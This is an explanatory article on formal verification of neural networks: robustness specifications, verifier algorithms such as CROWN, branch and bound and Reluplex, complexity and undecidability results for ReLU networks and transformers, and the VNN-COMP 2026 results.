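# Formal verification of neural network inference: its cost, its results, and why deployment relies on statistical checks

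## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a function that computes output numbers from input numbers using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the function follows, and people can rarely work them out from the weights. Engineers usually test a network on inputs they have collected, whereas a proof also covers the untested inputs in the set.

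"Verification" has two other meanings in this area. It can mean cryptographic evidence that a company ran the model it advertises, or a statistical estimate of how often a model fails. Both are useful, but neither is a proof that the model has a given property, and mistaking either for one makes a guarantee look stronger than it is.

### Networks as functions

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first. Each neuron then applies an operation called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. The output is the sum of the two results:

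$$z_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{output} = z_1 + z_2.$$

For the input (0.5, 0.5), this gives $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$ and an output of 1. A single run through the layers like this is called a forward pass, and running a trained network on an input to get an output is called inference.

Larger networks repeat the pattern. Each layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a vector $b$, applies an activation function $f$ such as ReLU, and passes the result, $f(Ax + b)$, to the next layer. As the network grows, the function it computes becomes opaque. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows two networks of identical shape. All the weights of one are 0, 1 or −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights like 0.33 and 1.13. Running it on the inputs 3 and 2 gives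 3.049, but it is hard to say what it computes in general.

A forward pass computes the output for only one input. Even a million passes would leave infinitely many inputs unchecked, so they can't prove that the output of the two-neuron network never exceeds 2. A short argument covers every input. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, the output is $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. If $x_1$ is smaller, the second neuron gives zero and the output is $x_1 + x_2$, which is also at most 2. A verifier is a program that searches for such arguments in networks that no human could analyze by hand.

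### Transformers in outline

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. It adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position. The model then passes the resulting sequence of vectors, one per token, through a stack of layers.

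Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions. For the vector $x$ at one position, the layer computes a query $q = Qx$. For every position $i$ that it may draw on, it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ in the same way, with two further weight matrices. The product of query and key gives a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

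$$a_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $n$ is the length of the key vectors. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result $y$ is a weighted average of the values. A layer usually runs several such attention heads in parallel and combines their results. In models that write text, each position draws only on itself and the positions before it.

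After attention, a small network of the kind described above processes each position separately. In both steps, the model adds the step's input back to its output and then normalises the resulting vector, rescaling its entries to a standard average and spread. Many recent models normalise before each step instead. These additions mainly help training, and Bollig treats them as optional in the definition, but a verifier has to handle them in any model that includes them.

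After the final layer, the model turns the last vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The surrounding program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 forward passes, and every pass after the first takes earlier outputs as part of its input.

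### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

The remaining definitions can be explained with a much smaller network, one that classifies images from MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The classifier takes an image's 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and returns ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score.

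Nobody can prove that the classifier reads digits correctly, because nobody can state mathematically which arrays of pixels are a 7. Bollig remarks about cats and dogs that anyone who could write down such a definition would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore settle for properties they can state. One is fairness, meaning that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity changes. Another is equivalence, meaning that two networks give the same answers, which would let an operator safely replace a large network with a smaller one.

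A specification is the precise statement of such a property. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. Verifiers share a language for writing these pairs, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives that language a formal foundation. By convention, a file in this language describes a violation of the property, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input causes that violation.

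For image classifiers the usual specification is local robustness. Take one image $x_0$ and a small number $\epsilon$. In the notation of Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, lightly adapted, the classifier $f$ is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall x:\quad \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax} f(x) = \operatorname{argmax} f(x_0).$$

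The expression $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, and argmax picks out the digit with the highest score. The property holds if the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to $\epsilon$, in any combination. If pixels come in 256 shades and $\epsilon$ is two shades, every pixel has at least three permitted values, so even this toy problem has at least $3^{784}$ images to consider, or roughly $10^{374}$.

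The formula does not include the correct answer, so a classifier that misreads a 7 as a 1 can still be robust on that image. A network that returns "7" for every image is robust everywhere.

A counterexample is an input that violates the specification, in this case an image within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ that the network classifies as a different digit. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer, often because time ran out. Researchers usually include a time limit in the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which each task consists of a network, a specification and a timeout.

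A verifier is sound if no counterexample exists whenever it claims to have proved a property (*SoundnessBench*, 2024). It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute ranges that are certain to contain every value a neuron can take, and when those ranges are too wide, they cannot determine whether the property holds.

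Soundness matters more than completeness, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so they put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation when two tools disagree. Anyone can check a counterexample with a single forward pass, but there is no such quick test for a claim that none exists.

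### Four kinds of assurance

Suppose a bank sends images of handwritten digits from cheques to another company, which runs a classifier on them and sends back the readings. If the bank receives a "7", it might want any of several different assurances about that reading.

A proof of local robustness would show that no smudge within $\epsilon$, even one a forger chose carefully, could have changed how the network read this image. It would not show that the digit is a 7, or that the company used this network.

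That last worry calls for a proof of inference, which is cryptographic evidence that the agreed model produced this output from this input. It covers a single run. If the model misreads the digit, the proof is still valid, because the agreed model did produce that misreading.

A statistical certificate bounds how often something goes wrong. The company could draw random images from the neighbourhood of $x_0$, run the classifier on each, and conclude with 99% confidence that at most one in a thousand gets a different digit. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) distinguish local robustness, which requires every image in the neighbourhood to keep the same answer, from a probabilistic version, which measures the share that do. If one image in a million changes the answer, the classifier scores 0.999999 on the probabilistic measure and still fails the formal one. Levy and colleagues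 have random disturbances in mind, such as a scratched camera lens. The share is arguably the more useful number for those, but it is much less useful against a forger, who does not draw images at random.

The option that takes the least computation is a diagnostic, a number that tends to go along with failure but proves nothing. One example is the gap between the highest and second-highest of the ten scores. The forward pass has already produced both scores, so the check takes almost no extra computation, and a narrow gap is a reasonable ground for sending the cheque to a human. But a wide gap guarantees nothing by itself, and any failure rate the company attaches to it has to come from a separate statistical study.

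### Once per model or once per input

The total work of verification depends heavily on how often someone has to produce a proof. Some specifications concern the model as a whole. For example, a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions might be required to advise a right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. This condition describes a whole region of inputs, so engineers can spend days on one proof before release, and it then covers every flight on which such a situation arises until someone changes the weights.

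The formula for local robustness contains a particular input $x_0$, so a proof covers only the neighbourhood of that input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that proofs around one set of images do not carry over to images outside it, and that no finite collection of neighbourhoods could practically cover the input space. This limitation matters little in research, where the aim is usually to compare networks on a fixed test set. Le and Cao, for example, checked 100 images per network with a limit of five minutes each, so checking one network at one value of $\epsilon$ took at most a little over eight hours.

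A live service does not know its inputs in advance, so it would have to produce a new proof for every request. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes roughly this, with a robustness check on each input as it arrives. With Le and Cao's five-minute time limit, a service that receives one request per second would need up to 300 verifiers running in parallel, and users might wait five minutes for the service to classify a digit. Many proofs finish sooner, but this is a small classifier that needs one forward pass per request, while a language model needs hundreds.

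One way out would be to prove robustness everywhere at once, but the simplest version of that property is false for any classifier worth having. Change an image of a 3 into an image of a 7 by tiny steps and at some step the answer must flip, so the images on either side of that step violate it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore ask for robustness only where the network is confident, and measure confidence by the gap between the top score and the runner-up. A network is globally robust at level $\delta$ if no permitted change alters the answer on any input whose gap is at least $\delta$. (Their definition treats one class at a time.)

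With such a proof, the operator of a live service would do the heavy computation once and then only compare the gap with $\delta$ for each request. The gap, which was only a diagnostic for the bank, would become a guarantee because a theorem would justify the threshold. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) combines work done once per model with work done once per input in a related way. Designers build the network for global robustness from the start, and a separate function certifies individual outputs. However, as Athavale and colleagues explain, a global proof is known to take more computation than a local one, because it must relate two runs of the network to each other across the whole input space, while a local proof concerns single runs near one input.

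A proof of inference or a diagnostic applies to a single answer. Statistical certificates can cover either one input or a whole model. Levy and colleagues sample around a single input, while Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use sampling to assess a model over all the inputs they consider meaningful.

An aircraft maker with a network of a few hundred neurons and a company that serves a language model to millions of people are therefore looking for very different assurances. Each operator has to work out which of these assurances it can feasibly obtain, and what it loses by choosing one that is easier to obtain.

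## How does a verifier prove a property, and why does the cost grow so fast?

Most verifiers compute a range for the network's output. If the range is too wide to show whether the property holds, they split the problem into cases and compute a range for each. Computing one range takes little time, but the number of cases can double with every additional neuron.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, with a wider set of inputs, is enough to show both operations. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

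$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5.

### Intervals, lines and cases

Interval arithmetic is the quickest method. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for $h_2$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$, but adding the two intervals ignores that both neurons receive the same $x_2$.

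A linear relaxation keeps track of that connection. For $z$ between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from $(-2, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, so $\max(0, z) \le (z+2)/2$. Applying this to both neurons gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 2}{2} + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

This time $x_2$ cancels and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still too high. The line is loosest at $z = 0$, where it gives 1 and ReLU gives 0.

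Splitting removes the looseness because once the signs of $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so the whole network becomes a linear function.

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| positive | negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| negative | positive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

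The true maximum is 2, which proves the claim.

A neuron is undecided if the verifier's bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative. With $k$ undecided neurons there can be $2^k$ cases. Fifty undecided neurons can give about $10^{15}$ cases, which would take about 36 years to check at a million cases per second. The number of undecided neurons depends on the range of inputs under consideration as well as on the network. If $x_1$ lay between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums would always be positive, $y$ would equal $2x_1$, and the verifier would not need to split the problem into cases. Small neighbourhoods are therefore much easier to verify than large ones.

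A verifier can often skip some of the cases. Suppose it first splits only on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. If the sum is negative, $h_1$ is zero and $y$ equals $h_2$, which is at most 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split that half further. If the sum is positive, the relaxation still gives an upper bound of 3, and the verifier has to split again on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. The proof then has three cases instead of four. This alternation between computing bounds and splitting is called branch and bound. On a large network, a proof may finish only because the verifier can skip cases.

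Splitting the inputs also works. If the verifier cuts the range of $x_2$ into four equal strips, plain interval arithmetic gives exactly 2.5 on each strip, which is just enough. But this approach suits networks with few inputs, because cutting each of an MNIST image's 784 pixel ranges in half would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

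### Four families of methods

The best-known methods for computing bounds with lines belong to the CROWN family. For an undecided neuron whose input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, they use

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The program works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by one of its two lines, until it has a bound in terms of the inputs alone. The example above needed only upper lines because $y$ increases with both neurons. An upper bound on $h_1 - h_2$ also needs a lower line for $h_2$. Giving that line a slope of $\alpha = 1$ produces a bound of 3, while $\alpha = 0$ produces 2, the true maximum. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that tightens the bound.

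Bound propagation takes time polynomial in the size of the network. It is sound but incomplete, since each undecided neuron can add slack to the bounds and no choice of slopes is guaranteed to remove all of it. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, does little beyond bound propagation. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if the bounds aren't tight enough to prove the property.

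Branch and bound turns these bounds into a complete method for ReLU networks. In the worst case it splits every undecided neuron, and each remaining case is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly and efficiently. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, runs the bound computations on graphics processors and includes each case's sign conditions in them. The recently added Clip-and-Verify removes parts of the input region that the tool has already settled. Kaulen and colleagues report that it more than halved the problem size and running time on one class of control problems. Completeness is harder to obtain for smooth operations, because the pieces of a curve are still curved however finely a program divides it. A claim that holds with no margin may therefore never be settled.

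Mixed-integer programming hands the cases to a general optimiser. Each undecided neuron gets a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. For the neurons in the example, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 2b, \qquad h \le z + 2(1 - b).$$

If $b = 1$, the constraints force $h = z$, and if $b = 0$, they force $h = 0$. The optimiser maximises $y$ under these constraints, and since the encoding is exact, the method is complete. The optimiser usually begins by letting $b$ take fractional values. Adding the last two constraints then gives $2h \le z + 2$, the same line as before, and so the same bound of 3. To lower the bound to 2, the optimiser has to do its own branching. The 2s in the constraints come from the range of $z$, and tighter ranges give a tighter starting bound. This is why α,β-CROWN first runs α-CROWN to tighten the ranges when it uses this method on smaller networks.

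The fourth approach is satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver pairs a program that chooses between logical alternatives with one that checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities can all hold at once. In the example, the solver looks for an input with $y > 2.5$. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the obvious encoding works poorly because it turns each ReLU into an either-or statement, and the solver may end up checking every combination.

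*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off most of that work. Its algorithm stores each neuron's input $z$ and output $h$ as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation. For instance, it might hold $z = 1$ and $h = 0$ while it repairs something else. It then changes one of the two to restore the relation, and splits the neuron into cases only if the same pair keeps needing repair. In the paper's experiments, many ReLUs never needed a split. The method is sound and complete, but its worst case is still exponential. NeuralSAT, a more recent SMT-style tool, also records combinations of signs that turn out to be impossible so that it doesn't explore them again.

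### Training a network so that a proof is easier

Certified training changes the network itself, whereas the methods above take it as given. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training image. Training with interval bounds instead computes intervals for the class scores over the image's whole neighbourhood, and reduces the error for the worst combination, in which the correct class has its lowest score and every other class has its highest. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which tends to leave fewer neurons undecided.

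The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained with current methods and checked with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust.

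| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-layer | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 7-layer, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 7-layer | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 7-layer, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

With ordinary training, good CIFAR-10 classifiers reach well above 90% accuracy. A guarantee against changes of two shades per pixel therefore lowers accuracy by perhaps ten points, and a guarantee against eight shades lowers it far more. With the eight-shade guarantee, the network misclassifies over 40% of unaltered photographs, which is too many for all but a few applications.

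Even networks trained for provability can take a lot of computation to verify. At 2/255, the wider network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy. The verifier certified 576 fewer of the 10,000 test images for this network but also timed out on 775 more, so it may be just as robust. Across all six networks in the study, including two trained on a harder set of images, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out.

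### Does the cost lie in the tools or in the problem?

How long a proof takes depends partly on how the network is written down, and it can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function. For example, any number $z$ equals $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$, an identity that Bollig's lecture notes use in a proof. An engineer could use it to replace a linear neuron with two ReLU neurons without changing any output. If $z$ can take either sign, both new neurons are undecided. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, similarly rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided neurons. They use it to make old competition problems hard again.

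A better tool might detect such disguises, but almost certainly no tool can avoid the exponential growth altogether. Katz and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, and argued from this that verifying such networks is NP-complete.

A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause at once. To build the network, write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "$b$ is false" by $1 - b$. One ReLU neuron then evaluates the clause:

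$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - a - (1 - b) - c\bigr).$$

The result is 0 if $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven. The results for all $m$ clauses add up to $m$ exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. An input that brings the sum to $m$ is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a proof that the sum always stays below $m$ shows that the formula has no solution.

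There is one complication, because a network's inputs are real numbers. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of every clause add up to 1.5, and the network accepts any formula at all. The construction needs extra neurons that reject values between 0 and 1. The ones printed in the Reluplex paper do not do this. They compute

$$\max(0,\; \epsilon - x) + \max(0,\; x - 1 + \epsilon)$$

and require a result between 0 and $\epsilon$, but at $x = 0.5$ the result is 0, which passes. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this flaw and another in the proof, and the theorem stands. A test that works is to require $\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 1)$ to be 0, since on the interval from 0 to 1 that happens only at the two ends.

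The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses this construction to turn 100 random formulas into networks. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, and they have up to 100 variables, with five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, so at most 700. The right answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can be used to catch verifiers that give wrong ones.

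NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore give fast algorithms for scheduling, routing and thousands of other problems that have resisted them for decades. Nobody has proved that such a verifier is impossible, but few computer scientists expect one. NP-completeness also explains why a counterexample is much easier to check than a claim that none exists, which probably has no short proof in general.

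Sälzer and Lange also examined what makes the problem hard. It stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, a single output, and weights and biases that take only one negative value, zero and one positive value. But for any fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, it takes polynomial time, because a program can try every combination of signs for the ReLU inputs and solve a linear program for each. With no ReLUs, one linear program is enough.

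### Later theorems about small networks

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 rule out other ways around the difficulty, such as limiting the number of inputs. Having few inputs does make networks with one hidden layer easier to verify. With 32 ReLU neurons and three inputs, for example, the maximum must lie at one of at most 8,436 points where the boundaries between linear pieces meet each other or the edges of the input region, and a program can check them all. But the number of such points grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm for somewhat deeper networks can keep the number of inputs out of the exponent.

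Verification gets harder as networks get deeper. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Such a narrow network can still be complicated because a layer can fold the interval in half and stretch it back to full length. Twenty of these layers compute a function with about a million linear pieces.

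The same proof shows that even approximating a network's lowest output is hard. The constructed network outputs 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise never outputs less than one half. A tool that could always compute the lowest output to within 0.2 would therefore solve 3-SAT. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that for small networks run repeatedly on their own output, approximating the worst-case output to within some fixed error is also NP-hard. This holds for some smooth activation functions as well as for ReLU. So bound propagation can be fast on every network, but neither it nor any other fast method can give tight bounds on every network unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm.

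*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the worst-case difficulty of verification. By contrast, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on contrived examples but fast once they are perturbed by noise. The proof uses the fact that it is hard even to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. For a formula with 600 clauses, Soltanalian's network has a maximum output of 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190, which leaves a margin of at least 10 either way, and this margin grows in proportion to the size of the formula. Noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ on every weight almost never shifts the output that far. Therefore,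 under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

Verification is even harder when the weights are uncertain. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose weights are known only to within a tolerance. Even without any ReLUs, verifying these networks is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as anything in NP. Tightening the tolerance doesn't remove the difficulty. The polynomials arise because each layer multiplies its uncertain weights by values that already depend on the uncertain weights of earlier layers.

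### Transformers and inputs of any length

A ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs, so a verifier can finish in principle. A transformer in its mathematical form can take text of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how this affects the verification of encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return a verdict on it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Many verification problems contain this one. For instance, to check that a filter never accepts a message in which some key lacks its value, a verifier has to determine whether the filter accepts at least one such message.

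They proved that the question is undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists commonly study, which means no program can answer it correctly for every such encoder. The proof uses a puzzle with square tiles and rules about which tiles may sit next to or above each other. The puzzle is to decide whether some triangular arrangement, of any size, obeys the rules and has the right first and last tiles. No algorithm solves every such puzzle, because the rows of tiles can record the successive steps of any computer program.

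The encoder reads an arrangement as a text, tile by tile. Its first two layers work out the row and column of each tile. The third compares each tile with its neighbour in the same row and the tile in the same column of the next row, and the fourth checks that no comparison failed. The encoder accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Four layers are enough, although the construction relies on an unusual position code and on hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Limiting the numbers to a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length does not make the problem easier.

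Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether ordinary softmax attention leads to the same result. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that it does, using a simpler model. Two attention layers suffice, with no information about word order. If every position gets equal weight, attention computes the share of each token in the text. From those shares, the network can test whether the token counts satisfy a given polynomial equation. The encoder then accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which has been known since 1970 to have no general algorithm. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) also proves undecidability for state space models, a rival design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running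 summary forward.

Real models are more limited than this because they have a maximum input length and store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that either limit makes the question decidable.

If texts can have at most $n$ tokens, a program can in principle try every one. The problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by $n$ itself. It is complete for the much larger class NEXPTIME if $n$ is written as an ordinary number, which takes few digits even when $n$ is huge. A model with 100,000 possible tokens and a maximum length of 100,000 tokens has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible texts of full length.

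With fixed-width numbers and position codes that repeat at regular intervals, deciding whether the encoder accepts at least one text is in NEXPTIME for both softmax and hardmax, even with no limit on text length. Under these conditions, the attention layers can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any sufficiently long text contains stretches that can be removed without changing whether the encoder accepts it. If the encoder accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length. The matching lower bound requires arbitrary position codes, which keep the problem decidable but make it NEXPTIME-hard. This is a firmer obstacle than NP-completeness, because NEXPTIME-hard problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

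Verification gets even harder with masking, the rule that each position sees only earlier ones. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies masked transformers in which each attention head copies from a single position. When several positions tie for the highest score, the head can take the latest one, so it can find the most recent occurrence of a given pattern. This lets a small transformer check an enormous counter written out in its input. For some transformers whose size is polynomial in $n$, the shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens, which is more than four billion at $n = 5$.

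Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them are equivalent. In practice, this means doubly exponential time. These results hold at fixed precision. If ties go to the earliest position instead, the first problem is in NEXPTIME. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave fixed-precision softmax for future work, so the theorem does not yet cover the attention that deployed language models use. A shortest counterexample of four billion tokens would also be irrelevant to a model that can't read that many, and limiting the input length returns the problem to the less extreme classes above.

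### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that no complete method is fast on every network, and their proofs build the hard networks out of logic formulas, tiles and counters. There is no obvious reason why training on photographs or text would produce such networks, and Soltanalian says that his theorem does not cover typical trained networks. In practice, verification has been easier than the worst case, at least for small models. Katz and colleagues found that ignoring ReLUs that didn't matter shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. In Kaulen's experiments, 95% of the checks finished within the time limit, although those networks had the benefit of certified training.

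The theorems also concern complete methods, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that even their undecidability result leaves room for incomplete ones. A bound-propagation tool can process a transformer in polynomial time for inputs of a fixed length, and whatever it proves is true. Complexity theory implies that such a tool must sometimes return "unknown", but it doesn't determine how often that happens on the networks people want to verify.

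## What have verifiers proved so far, and what did it cost?

In July 2026 the best verifier settled 94% of the problems in the main track of the field's annual competition. Most of the networks were small, and the problems involving large networks were narrow. Nearly all the time limits were minutes or less, which is fast for a check before release but slow if every request has to be checked.

### The 2026 competition

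Thirteen tools from eleven teams took part. The organisers ran them on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and an Nvidia A10G graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three used one with 64 processors and no graphics card. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and its proposer chooses a time limit for each instance. The rules cap the sum of these limits at six hours per benchmark, although two benchmarks exceeded that. In the main track, a benchmark's average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for VGG16, a large image classifier.

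The main track, called the regular track, contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for the top four tools and SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant.

| Place | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Score (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
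| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances in all, and it also settled all 245 in the smaller extended track. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so the 18 instances for VGG16 count as much towards the score as the 1,080 for the sentence classifiers.

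Proofs were harder to find than counterexamples. SuperSimple followed gradients to find 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but it found only 27% as many proofs. That gap is partly by design, because the proposers of some image benchmarks had removed the instances that basic bound propagation could already prove.

Choices like this make the 94% hard to interpret. The sentence classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters, make up almost a third of the instances, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 instances. It would probably have done better on images drawn at random, since the proposers had filtered out the easy ones. But they had also trained these networks using CROWN's bounds, which makes the networks easier to verify than ordinary classifiers. So these figures don't predict how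 a verifier would do on a network trained without verification in mind.

Comparison with the previous year's contest gives only a rough measure of progress. Kaulen and colleagues report eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year too. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, although the two reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is right, the tool did not change while its rivals and the benchmarks did. The organisers suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

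### Why the parameter count misleads

α,β-CROWN settled every instance for both the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million parameters, and one of the smallest, which has 275. It had much more trouble with some networks of intermediate size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Number of inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
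| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

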